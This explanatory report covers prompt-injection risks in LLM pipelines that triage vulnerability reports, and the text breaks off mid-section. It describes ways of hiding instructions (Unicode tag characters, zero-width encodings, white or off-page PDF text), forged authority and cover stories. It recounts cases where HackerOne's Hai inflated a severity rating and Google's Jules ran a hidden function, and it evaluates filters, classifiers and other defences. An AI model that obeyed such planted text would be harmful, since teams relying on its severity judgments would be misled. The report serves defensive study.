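# Security risks of using language models to process threat assessments and vulnerability disclosures

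## What these pipelines do and what can go wrong in them

Security triage means deciding whether a report or alert is valid, how severe it is and who must act on it. Companies, software projects and government bodies now pass a growing share of this work to large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text from text, which summarise the incoming documents, score them and send them on. The LLM is part of a pipeline, a series of steps that begins when a document arrives and ends with a decision. Many of these documents come from outsiders, some of whom want the decision to be wrong. Much of the material must also stay secret until a fix exists.

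A vulnerability report describes a flaw in a product, including the affected version, the steps that trigger the flaw and what an attacker would gain. Some reports only warn of a general problem. Others include a proof of concept, which *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, by the long-established American coordinator CERT/CC, explains is an actual example of how to attack the flaw. Security alerts usually come from automated tools, such as a scanner that flags a suspicious line of code or a monitoring tool that flags a suspicious login, and they quote the evidence. Threat assessments are less structured documents in which analysts describe who is attacking whom, by what means and how worried the reader should be. Engineers who write fixes, administrators who install them and agencies that issue public warnings all act on this material, often without seeing the original.

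The following example is invented, but the steps the PDF goes through resemble those in real systems. A national incident-response team, the government body that helps ministries, hospitals and companies deal with attacks, receives a 12-page PDF from a researcher nobody on the team has met. The PDF describes a flaw in a VPN gateway, the machine through which staff reach an organisation's internal network from outside, and includes a proof of concept. The researcher says anyone on the internet can use the flaw to take over the gateway.

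### Disclosure, scores and deadlines

The researcher wrote to the team privately because publishing the flaw would reveal it to attackers before anyone could fix it. Reporting a flaw privately so that the maker can prepare a fix before publication is called coordinated disclosure. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, would call the researcher both finder and reporter, the company that makes the gateway the vendor, the organisations that run it deployers, and the team the coordinator. The agreed period during which they all keep the flaw secret is the embargo. CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely the longer an embargo lasts and the more parties know about the flaw. A company that runs an LLM service on the team's behalf is arguably one more party.

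The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) helps the team express how severe a flaw is. It turns stated properties of the flaw, such as the privileges an attacker needs beforehand, into a score from 0 to 10, and a compact line of text called the vector string records the values behind the score. CVSS measures only severity and "is not a measure of risk", according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US standards institute NIST. A severe flaw in a machine that nobody can reach may matter less than a moderate one in a machine already under attack.

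Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that turns facts about a flaw into an action instead of a number. The version in *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, takes five inputs: whether attackers already exploit the flaw, its technical impact, whether an attacker can automate the attack, how far essential functions depend on the product, and the harm to public well-being. The four possible outcomes, from least to most urgent, are Track (no action for now), Track*, Attend, and Act (fix as soon as possible, with the leadership involved). A coordinator such as the invented team might use the smaller set of outcomes in CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, which are to decline the report, track it, or coordinate a response.

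Deadlines under the US directive BOD 26-04 depend heavily on a few inputs. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* reports that US agencies must adopt these deadlines by 7 December 2026. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* prints the directive's full table, which has four inputs with two possible answers each. Suppose the VPN gateway faces the internet and the flaw is not yet on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. If attackers can automate the attack and gain total control, the deadline is three days. If the answer on automation is changed to no, the deadline becomes 14 days. If the impact is also changed from total to partial, it becomes 60 days, even if everyone agrees that the flaw is real.

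Ordinary software can look up whether a flaw is on the list, and an up-to-date inventory can settle whether the gateway faces the internet. Automation and impact require judgment, and for a new flaw the main evidence about them is the report itself. Once a flaw is on the list, no combination of the other answers allows more than 14 days. A newly reported flaw under embargo usually isn't on the list yet, so the team has little other evidence and depends most heavily on the model's reading of the document.

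### Why institutions hand the work to a model

The most obvious reason to use an LLM pipeline is the volume of reports. Elastic, which makes search and security software, received over 1,390 reports through its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws) in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* says a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to review a typical report. At that rate, the reports would take about 700 to 1,400 hours over six months, roughly the full-time work of one experienced person. Analysts spend most of their time on reports that they close without finding a vulnerability to fix. Elastic puts the cost of its LLM pipeline at about $2 a report. It also sells the workflow software the pipeline is built on, so its favourable account of the pipeline should be treated with some caution. Its count of incoming reports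 is less open to bias, and many others describe the same pressure.

Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people find the same bugs with the same tools (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026). In October 2026, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty program after a surge of invalid AI-generated reports (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

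The flood includes good reports as well as junk, and the mix can change quickly, as it has at curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, used to confirm more than 15% of submissions as vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*. By October 2026 quality had rebounded. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes submissions as "high quality in large volumes", with many duplicates, and says each takes hours to days to assess. The good reports take longer to assess than the bad ones did, and many describe a bug accurately but are wrong about whether it matters for security. A filter that only removes nonsense would therefore no longer save a project like curl much time, which creates pressure to let a model make finer judgments about severity and context.

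Organisations could limit intake instead. GitHub now requires a working proof of concept with every submission, which shifts some of the work back to the sender. According to HotHardware's *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, which draws on the Financial Times, Apple capped the number of reports a researcher may keep open, and the cap stopped a start-up from submitting a macOS flaw that could give an attacker full control of the machine. Apple later contacted the firm. This case shows that a cap can block a report of a serious flaw, though one case does not show that caps do more harm than good.

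Defenders also have less time to respond to attacks. The security firm Mandiant puts the mean time-to-exploit at minus seven days, which means that attackers often exploit a flaw a week before a patch exists. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) gives this as the reason many teams are looking at LLM agents. CISA likewise linked its June 2026 directive to the number of flaws that AI finds and the shrinking time to fix them (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*). Anthropic suggests that defenders use its models for first-round triage and for spotting duplicates. Walton (2026) passed this advice on to a mailing list of open-source maintainers in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, but added that a project that lets AI both find and triage bugs needs a very thorough set of tests, since fewer humans will be watching.

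### From the inbox to the decision

In the invented case, the PDF arrives by email, and the intake software gives it a case number and stores the file. A model may already be used at this stage. HackerOne, the platform through which Elastic receives its reports, runs its own AI-assisted triage on submission, and a report that fails this triage never reaches Elastic's more careful pipeline.

Text extraction comes next. An LLM that works on text cannot use a PDF directly, so a program extracts the characters, perhaps runs image recognition on the screenshots, and produces a plain-text version. The model receives this version, which may differ from the laid-out page an analyst sees when opening the original.

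The pipeline then retrieves reference material (retrieval-augmented generation), because a model with no local knowledge makes poor decisions. For the VPN gateway, this could be the team's scoring rules, earlier reports about the same vendor and a register of which ministries run the product. GitHub's Security Lab, which uses LLMs to triage alerts from GitHub's code scanner, gives the model the reasons people gave for dismissing earlier alerts in the same project. This removes false alarms that no general rule would catch, but it also means that old judgments become evidence for new ones. Retrieval can go wrong even if nobody tampers with the material, because internal documentation is often stale or contradictory. Czarniak describes how a model might retrieve an outdated diagram and confidently infer a protection that no longer exists.

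Now the model analyses the report. Builders tend to break this into small tasks, since a model given one long instruction often leaves steps out. At GitHub, the model first collects facts about an alert, with exact file and line references, and checks them against known causes of false alarms. It then writes a report and checks it for gaps before the system opens an issue for a human. Although the model has only basic tools for fetching and searching files, the process uncovered about 30 real vulnerabilities. Elastic's system, by contrast, can run the submitter's steps in an isolated test environment. For the invented team, this stage produces a one-page summary, a CVSS vector and a proposed SSVC outcome.

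Routing decides which queue the case enters. The duty officer sees the case within the hour if the proposal is "coordinate", but it may sit for weeks if the proposal is "track". This step is usually routine code that acts on the model's answer, so a wrong answer does damage without anyone noticing.

A human reviewer then reads the case and approves, changes or rejects the proposal. At Elastic, a person makes the final decision on every external action. If the reviewer sees only the one-page summary, they will not notice what the model left out of it. In the last step, the external action, the team tells the vendor, warns the operators, opens a ticket or publishes an advisory. The team can quietly correct a mistake only before this step, because the action passes information to someone else.

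### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's text separate, so the database never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs may never have an equivalent fix.

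A language model can treat a sentence in a report as an order because it receives the report and the team's instruction to summarise and score it as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts the next token. Developers can make an attack harder by putting markers around the report's text and by training the model to give priority to the operator's words. But the markers are also text, and the priority is a learned tendency, so nothing in the mechanism prevents the model from following an instruction in the report.

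Prompt injection exploits this. It is direct when a user types the hostile instruction to the model. It is indirect when an attacker places text in material that the model will later read, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's LLM to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The researcher with the PDF is in the same position, with no account or password for the team's system but a document that the system is certain to process.

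The post's argument from architecture is cautiously worded and is not a proof, but experiments so far support it. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences. They also traced the weakness to inputs of different trustworthiness sharing one context with no isolation of privileges between them. They tested eight defences, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

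Wang and colleagues find that many defences do well on standard tests because they suppress whatever the model picks up from its surroundings. This works when the user's request already specifies the whole task, but they point out that real agents often have to let what they read determine what they do. Triage is surely such a case, since the PDF is supposed to change the score, and a system that let nothing in it influence the outcome would be safe but useless. A report can also mislead without containing any instruction, by being wrong in a plausible way, and even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent that.

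If the confusion cannot be cured, the sensible course is to limit the damage it can do. David C suggests thinking of the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The designer should then assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. David C also takes a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The invented team would not let an unknown researcher search its case archive or send mail in its name, so under this rule the model should not be able to do those things while the researcher's PDF is in its context. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad place for an LLM.

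### What is at risk, and from whom

Three things can go wrong with the VPN report. The team can reach the wrong decision, such as allowing 60 days when three were called for. The document can leak, exposing a working attack on a product that nobody has fixed yet. Or someone can misuse the access the team gave the system, such as its credentials and its ability to send messages or change records. These problems overlap, since an attacker can use a hijacked tool to leak the document. Researchers have concentrated on hijacking and wrong outputs. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues classified, 30 targeted the integrity of what the system does and only four targeted confidentiality. These counts reflect what academics chose to study and are weak evidence of what attackers do.

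The most obvious adversary is an outsider who submits a report. Elastic considers instructions in the text of a report the most likely attack on its own pipeline, because submitting a report requires no special access. A bounty hunter wants a higher score, but a group already exploiting the flaw wants a lower one. It could send a second, weaker report of the same bug, hoping to lower the first report's score.

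An intruder can get text to the triage model without writing to the team. Suppose someone tries to log in to the gateway and enters an instruction to an LLM as the username. The login fails, the gateway records the attempt, a monitoring tool copies the record into an alert, and the triage model receives it as evidence. A rule that distrusts only outside email would miss this text because it arrives in a record written by the organisation's own equipment. Wang and colleagues list log files among the places where attackers have hidden instructions.

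Attackers can also get in through suppliers. The team may connect its model to plug-ins that look up software versions or translate foreign reports. Czarniak warns that a silent update can make a harmless plug-in hostile, and that comments in third-party source code can contain instructions for a scanning agent to overlook vulnerabilities or send out secrets. An insider has less need for deception because they have legitimate access to the embargoed file and perhaps to the scoring rules and past cases that the model uses.

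Malice may still be the rarer cause of leaks. CERT/CC advises that when confidential information about a flaw appears in public, the cause might be a simple misunderstanding or mismatched expectations, and in rare cases a malicious act. The threat model should therefore include careless employees as well as spies and bounty hunters. On the invented team, an analyst might paste all twelve pages into a public chatbot late on a Friday to get a quick summary, or give the triage service an administrator's password because arranging more limited access would have taken until Monday.

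## Hidden instructions in submitted documents, and what filtering catches

The text the pipeline extracts from the VPN report usually matches the twelve pages an analyst sees. But a file can contain characters that no viewer displays, and many extraction programs keep them. An instruction hidden this way is a smuggled payload, which the model receives but a human reader does not see.

### How text disappears from the page

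The simplest method does not even need a PDF. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number called a code point, contains a little-used block of "tag" characters from U+E0000 to U+E007F. They mirror ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation marks, so anyone can convert a character by adding the hexadecimal number E0000 to its code point. The harmless word "VPN" converts like this:

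| Letter | Ordinary code point | Tag code point | Name of the tag character |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | U+0056 | U+E0056 | TAG LATIN CAPITAL LETTER V |
| P | U+0050 | U+E0050 | TAG LATIN CAPITAL LETTER P |
| N | U+004E | U+E004E | TAG LATIN CAPITAL LETTER N |

Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* prints a longer listing of this kind. Under the Unicode rules, software that doesn't support tag characters displays nothing for them and leaves the neighbouring text unchanged. *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, quotes that rule and credits the attack to Riley Goodside. In January 2024, Goodside posted an ordinary-looking text whose invisible part made ChatGPT generate an image.

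Other invisible characters can also hide text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) describes a binary code in which one zero-width character stands for 0 and another for 1, so "VPN" takes 24 characters. A third method uses variation selectors, which normally choose between two styles of the same symbol. There are 256 of them, one for every possible byte, and Paul Butler showed in February 2025 that a single emoji can carry a string of them. A filter that removes only the tag block misses both methods.

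File formats add more hiding places. Browsers do not display HTML comments, and researchers have used hidden comments on GitHub to make an assistant leak secrets. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) catalogues the methods for PDF. An author can make text white on a white background, shrink it to almost nothing, place it beyond the edge of the page, cover it with an image, or put it in a layer that is switched off. A PDF setting called text rendering mode 3 draws letters with neither fill nor outline, and a doctored font can map every letter to a blank shape. SecurityWeek's *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email* describes a researcher's demonstration in which white text in an email, invisible to the recipient, made Gemini end its summary with a phishing message.

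Extraction programs differ in which of these they keep. Murray reports that the common tool pdftotext skips switched-off layers and text beyond the page's outer boundary, whereas ChatGPT, given the PDF directly, read both. A safety check therefore has to examine exactly the text the model will get. If the check uses a different extractor, it may approve a file without processing the payload.

Metadata, such as a PDF's title and keywords, does not appear on any page. By contrast, the analyst can read text in a screenshot, but the extractor returns none of it until image recognition adds the words. Most people would miss near-white text on a white background in an image, but Murray found that the recognition software he used could read it.

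### What the hidden text asks for

Murray also collected 113 real documents with hidden prompts, mostly CVs and academic preprints. Nearly all the CVs contained instructions to recommend the candidate, and many of the preprints contained instructions to give a good review. A few documents had prompts meant to ruin a summary or to insert a phrase that would reveal that a reviewer had used a model. One web page contained an instruction to delete data. Murray found the documents by searching for phrases common in such prompts, so the collection gives examples of what people try but can't be used to estimate how often they try it.

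An attacker can hide instructions in a bug report. The obvious ones tell the model to assign a higher severity or a bigger reward. Less obvious ones skew the summary, for instance by telling the model to omit a condition that makes the flaw hard to exploit. Both kinds work even on a model that can only write text. Attackers can also tell the model to reveal its instructions or confidential material, or to call a tool, but this only matters if the model has secrets in its context or tools to call.

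### Hai and Jules

On 13 February 2024, Hazem Elsayad and Joseph Thacker filed report 2372363 with HackerOne, the bug bounty platform, about its AI assistant, Hai. Hai helps staff with incoming reports and suggests a severity when asked. The researchers wrote a mock report of a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. Such a flaw would typically be rated medium, according to *Discovering an Invisible Prompt Injection in HackerOne’s GenAI* (Matthews, 2024), an account published by Elsayad's employer, the security firm Cyrex. The mock report also contained tag characters. Hai rated the flaw critical and, according to Croft's *Silent Characters, Loud Breaks*, recommended a top-tier bounty. Matthews reports that Hai also insisted that the reporter deserved better treatment and, if the conversation went on long enough, began to suggest legal action against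 HackerOne.

This was a demonstration, and a person still had to ask Hai for its opinion and act on it. HackerOne paid the two researchers $2,500 for the finding. The two accounts of the fix differ. Croft, writing for the AI security company Gray Swan, says HackerOne now filters out tag characters before the text reaches Hai, has also told the model to ignore unseen characters, and passed a retest. Matthews mentions only the added instructions and presents character filtering as Cyrex's suggestion. Croft's account is later, so HackerOne may have added the filter after Matthews wrote. Both accounts are second-hand. The difference matters because a filter removes the payload before the text reaches the model, while an added instruction is only more text alongside the payload in the model's input.

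The second case involves Jules, a Google agent that takes on programming tasks, including issues filed on GitHub. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, from August 2025, describes an issue with a visible request for a one-line code comment and a hidden request, written in tag characters, for an extra function. Jules wrote, compiled and ran the function. Its interface copied the hidden characters intact but didn't display them. A careful user could have spotted the extra function in the plan Jules drew up beforehand, but Jules approved the plan automatically.

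Rehberger had reported the underlying behaviour of Google's Gemini models in February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. The models of that time were less capable. He says Gemini began to follow invisible text frequently, though not every time, with version 2.5, released in 2025. An application built on Gemini could therefore become vulnerable through a model upgrade, with no change to its own code.

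He reported the flaw in Jules in May 2025 and had seen no fix by August, and Google does not appear to have announced one since. *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (OECD, 2025) reports that Google declined in October to patch Gemini against the technique. Google treats it as social engineering rather than a security bug, according to Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini*. In April 2026, Gavish wrote for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Developers who build on these models should probably assume that they have to clean the input themselves. This is feasible, since the software company Sourcegraph fixed the same flaw in its coding agent, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*.

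Other models may be less susceptible. Graves gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models trivia questions with a hidden instruction to answer something else, and graded 8,308 outputs. Without tools or hints, no model followed the hidden text in more than 1.1% of cases. With a tool for running Python code, the rate was 0 to 11%. When the operator's prompt also explained how to decode the characters, the rate reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. The effect of the encoding varied by model. GPT-5.2 with tools and hints followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of the tag-character ones, whereas Claude Opus 4 followed every tag-character instruction.

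An outsider cannot write the operator's prompt, so the low figures are the relevant ones for a stranger's PDF. They are less reassuring for a triage agent that runs code to reproduce bugs, because that agent has the tool that Graves supplied. A report about a text-handling flaw may also have good reason to explain an encoding openly, but Graves put the hints only in the operator's prompt and did not test whether an explanation inside the document would have the same effect. Graves also did not test Gemini, the model family behind the Jules case.

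### Cleaning the characters

A filter can delete tag characters from vulnerability reports with almost no loss of useful content, because their main legitimate use today is in a few flag emoji, such as those of Scotland and Wales. The filter has to delete them explicitly, because the standard Unicode normalisation forms leave them in place. It should run last, after the pipeline has decoded HTML and extracted text from PDFs, because either step can produce new invisible characters. It should also cover everything the model reads, including usernames in log records.

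Broader filters damage more legitimate text. Graves warns that stripping all zero-width characters breaks some Indic scripts and many emoji, and recommends removing only the patterns that the known encodings use. Cyrex's proposal to remove every non-ASCII character would stop all the invisible alphabets, but it would also strip the accents from a researcher's name and delete an entire report in Greek or Hindi. Such a filter would suit Hai poorly, since HackerOne advertises it as multilingual.

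Security teams, unlike recruiters, may need hidden text as evidence. Report 2372363 was an honest vulnerability report that contained an invisible payload as its proof of concept. A filter that silently deleted the characters would have removed the evidence and confused the analyst. The invented team can avoid this by keeping the original file and replacing each run of invisible characters with a plain note such as "48 invisible characters removed here". The model then receives no decodable text, and the analyst knows where to look. The note is also useful evidence, because a long run of tag characters in a report about a VPN gateway has no obvious innocent explanation.

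Character cleaning does nothing against white text, hidden layers or off-page text, all of which consist of ordinary letters.

### Comparing the extracted text with the page

Murray's tool PhantomLint detects hidden text without needing to know how it was hidden. It first searches each block of a document for wording that resembles a prompt. For each suspicious block, it finds the smallest area of the page containing the block, renders that area as an image, blurs any low-contrast areas to imitate human eyesight, and runs optical character recognition (OCR) on the result. Words in the extracted text but missing from the OCR output are presumably invisible to a person, and the tool raises an alarm if they overlap with the suspicious wording.

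Suppose the invented team runs its PDF through a stricter version that compares every block. On page 3, the OCR software reads a zero in a memory address as the letter O, a trivial mismatch. The proof of concept on page 6 includes a string that any keyword filter would flag, but the comparison does not flag it because it appears in both versions. Page 8 has a screenshot of the gateway's login screen, whose words appear only in the OCR version, as expected. On page 11, the extractor returns two sentences below the list of references that are missing from the OCR version. They are in white, one-point type and contain a request for an automated reader to assign the highest severity.

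The two sentences are evidence about the sender or whoever last edited the file, but not that the flaw is invented. The gateway may still be vulnerable, so the team should not reject the report. It can discard the model's first summary, rerun the model on the extracted text without the two sentences, and have an analyst read the original with the hidden text exposed. It should not give the model the OCR version, because a single misread character can break exploit code.

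In Murray's tests, PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in all 26 synthetic documents and all 113 real ones. It raised only three false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop, so a half-year of reports at Elastic's volume would need roughly 26 hours of computing.

There are two reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. Murray found many of the real documents by searching for phrases that appear nearly word for word in the tool's list of suspicious phrases, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence that the tool would catch payloads with different wording. The default list has ten entries, aimed mostly at peer reviewers and recruiters, and the two sentences on page 11 might not match any of them. The low false-alarm rate also depends on that list. All three false alarms came from OCR errors next to suspicious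 wording, and a tool that compares every block, as the team's does, would run into OCR errors constantly. The team would have to ignore small mismatches and look only for missing sentences.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, instead look for traces of hiding in the structure of the file. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and trained a detector on both the text and features such as off-page coordinates, white text and tiny fonts. On 2,919 test documents, it missed only two of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. Half of the harmless files were matched variants of the same base documents, designed to make the task harder. The published accuracy on these variants implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of them and almost none of the untouched originals.

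Meta's text classifier PromptGuard caught only 25% of the same injected files when it received the extracted text alone. Extraction discards the coordinates, colours and fonts that show the injected text was invisible to readers, which is a good reason to screen the PDF before extracting its text.

However, the two models that used only structural features did poorly. The detector also had trouble with hiding methods missing from its training data. When an acrostic spelled out the message, the detector ranked the injected file above its harmless twin in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The test included no scanned documents. A searchable scan usually has an invisible text layer over the page image, often in the same rendering mode 3 that an attacker might use. A structural rule would flag this layer, while a comparison with the page image would find matching words and let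 it pass.

### Marking the untrusted text

Some text will get past both checks, so the pipeline can also put markers around the report and instruct the model not to obey anything between them. Fixed markers fail once an attacker knows them, because the attacker can put a fake closing marker in the report and follow it with text that appears to come from the operator.

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, choose a pair of markers at random for every request. Suppose there are *n* pairs, and an attack that guesses the wrong pair still succeeds with average probability *p*. An attacker who knows the whole list then succeeds with probability

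1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *p*

With 100 pairs and *p* at 5%, this comes to 5.95%. A longer list reduces only the chance of a lucky guess, so the result cannot fall below *p*, the rate at which the model follows instructions in text it has correctly recognised as lying between the markers.

The researchers tested the markers against 1,200 attack samples on a summarising agent, and between 1.83% (GPT-3.5) and 8.17% (Llama 3) of the attacks succeeded. Long markers with plain labels such as BEGIN worked best, and emoji worked badly. The method adds 0.06 milliseconds per request, blocks no legitimate reports and destroys no evidence, so there is little reason not to use it. The percentages are harder to rely on, because the models are old and the researchers refined the markers against variants of the strongest attacks in their own collection. A bounty hunter can also submit more than one report.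 If each report had an independent 2% chance of success, fifty would give a better than even chance of at least one success.

### Classifiers and the quoted attack

An injection classifier is a small model that estimates the probability that a text contains an attack. Many products place one in front of the main model and block any text that scores above a threshold. For vulnerability reports, this is the most troublesome defence, because a legitimate report may quote an attack string. For example, a proof of concept showing that a hospital's chatbot obeys hidden instructions has to include such an instruction.

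Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured how classifiers treat harmless text about security. Their set of 1,472 harmless prompts includes explanations of vulnerabilities, guardrail designs and technical documentation. These are the results for four ready-made classifiers at their default thresholds and for a simple list of keyword rules:

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless security text flagged |
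|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 3.5% | 22.9% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% |

The keyword rules flagged harmless discussions of security far more often than actual attacks. Shire and Kim also trained detectors. The best one reached an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were right, and 1 is perfect), but it still blocked 31% of the harmless security prompts from public collections. Adjusting the threshold did not help much. At every setting that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the detectors blocked at least 22% of these prompts on average, because they scored most of the wrongly flagged texts as near-certain attacks.

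Extra training on harmless examples nearly eliminated the problem for texts like those examples, but much of it remained for prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim did not test training data that matched the public prompts. *CAPTURE* (2025) describes detectors trained separately for each domain. A team with thousands of closed reports could try the same, though nobody seems to have published results for vulnerability reports.

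PIDS-Bench is a stress test made of chat messages and purpose-written examples, so its rates do not predict what a triage team would experience. In a broader test of document retrieval, *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a 5.7% false alarm rate for a complete set of defences, with most false alarms triggered by instruction-like content such as technical documentation. Vulnerability reports are surely closer to the stress test than ordinary office documents are. If 15 to 31% of the 1,390 reports Elastic received in half a year triggered an alarm, there would be roughly 210 to 440 alarms. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) also notes that classifiers wrongly flag many legitimate questions about prompt injection.

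Classifiers also miss the mildly worded attacks that a careful sender would prefer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a test of such an instruction inside an ordinary document. Three detectors gave it average attack probabilities of 7%, 0.5% and 0.3%. PromptGuard 2 reacted to how harmful a payload sounded and hardly at all to whether someone had planted an instruction in a document. ProtectAI's detector did worse when the surrounding text was coherent. A request to rate a flaw as critical sounds polite and harmless, and the bug report around it is coherent technical prose. A classifier may well pass such a request, even if it blocks an honest researcher's report for quoting an attack.

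The hypothetical team could still run a classifier, as long as an alarm sends the report to a person and never deletes it or lowers its priority. The classifier would be useful alongside the page comparison, because suspicious wording that nobody can see is a much stronger sign of an attack than suspicious wording in a code block.

Attacks adapted to a particular filter work much better than the fixed strings used in most tests. The review by Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers use automated search to generate payloads, while defenders mostly test against handwritten templates, which creates a "false sense of security". The CrackedPDFs and PIDS-Bench results also come from attacks that were not adapted to the filters being tested.

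### Training the model to ignore embedded instructions

Developers can also change the model itself. StruQ, a training method from researchers at Berkeley, puts the operator's instruction and the outside text in separate fields and strips any field markers from the outside text. It then trains the model on examples in which the outside text contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that sticks to the operator's task over the one that obeys the planted instruction. Meta SecAlign applies this approach to Llama models whose weights anyone can download.

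This kind of training doesn't block reports or discard evidence. But Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues point out that it takes more computing power than most developers of such systems have. A team that rents a commercial model usually cannot retrain it this way and depends on whatever its provider has done. The team could instead run Meta SecAlign on its own machines, but would then have to check whether that model is good enough at triage.

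General-purpose models already receive some training against obvious injections, and Graves's results suggest that this training helps at least some of them. Graves compared a plain hidden request with an aggressive one that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Claude Opus 4 followed the aggressive request in 24% of cases and the plain one in 32%, and GPT-5.2 followed them in 6% and 12%. Both models followed the aggressive request less often even though it always came with full decoding instructions, while many of the plain runs had only a partial hint or none. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the aggressive request more often (60% against 44%), but the fuller hints may explain that difference. A team cannot assume that a provider's newer or larger model resists better, and would have to test the exact model it uses.

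Vulnerability reports make this training harder to get right. Almost every good report contains instructions for reproducing the flaw, such as which page to open, what request to send and what response to look for. The model must understand these steps and repeat them accurately without carrying them out. If it learned to skip anything phrased as a command, it would lose the most useful part of the report. The training also covers only instructions, so it would not help if the VPN report falsely stated that only administrators can reach the vulnerable page.

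## Persuasive content that changes a severity judgment

A cover story is false but plausible content that leads the model to a wrong judgment without containing any instruction. It works because the report is supposed to influence the score. For example, a report might falsely state that only administrators can reach the vulnerable page. That statement would pass the filters and the page comparison because it is visible and looks just like the conditions in genuine reports.

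Senders may inflate the severity score to earn a larger bounty or waste the staff's time, or suppress it so that an attack or a flaw goes unnoticed. They can also use inflated reports to draw attention away from a real flaw. For example, a group already exploiting the VPN gateway could send thirty false reports of critical flaws in other products, leaving the analysts less time that week for the true report about the gateway.

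### Steering the verdict in plain sight

Forged authority is text falsely attributed to someone with the authority to make the judgment. The VPN report might state that the vendor's security team has already confirmed that the severity is low. In an alert, a username field might contain a note, supposedly from an administrator, saying the entry is whitelisted. The model cannot tell who wrote the text from the words alone.

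A sender can also imitate the system's own output. Suppose the last page of the PDF has the same layout as the team's one-page summaries, with a CVSS vector and a line reading "Proposed outcome: track". A language model predicts what comes next from everything before it, so a finished assessment in the expected format makes the model more likely to produce a matching one. The sender needs only one example to copy the layout, and may have one from an earlier case.

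Some vulnerability reports include their own severity rubric. The *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* from FIRST, which maintains the scoring system, explains that the base score assumes the "reasonable worst case" impact across different environments. A bounty hunter could quote that phrase accurately and add an invented table that rates any flaw in a security product as critical. A model that takes both as the applicable standard will apply the sender's rules. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often this works.

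A false claim about an attack's prerequisites can be hard to notice because the report may be right about the bug, the affected version and the consequences, and wrong only about whether the attacker has to log in first. A cover story in an alert gives an innocent reason for something suspicious, such as a maintenance ticket that explains a midnight login. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) found that a persistent attacker got alerts closed with strings containing cover stories rather than instructions.

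Persuasive content overlaps with prompt injection. For example, a forged administrator's note often gives an innocent explanation for an entry and ends with a request to mark it as benign. The best-known experiment on the subject used text that combined persuasion and instructions.

### An experiment with forged notes in log records

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied a model that helps analysts read security logs. Attackers control some of the fields in these logs, such as the username, web address and browser description. The researchers generated 200 log records for each condition, 120 of them malicious, with attacks such as SQL injection and password guessing. They added a payload to one attacker-controlled field in each malicious record and gave the records to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

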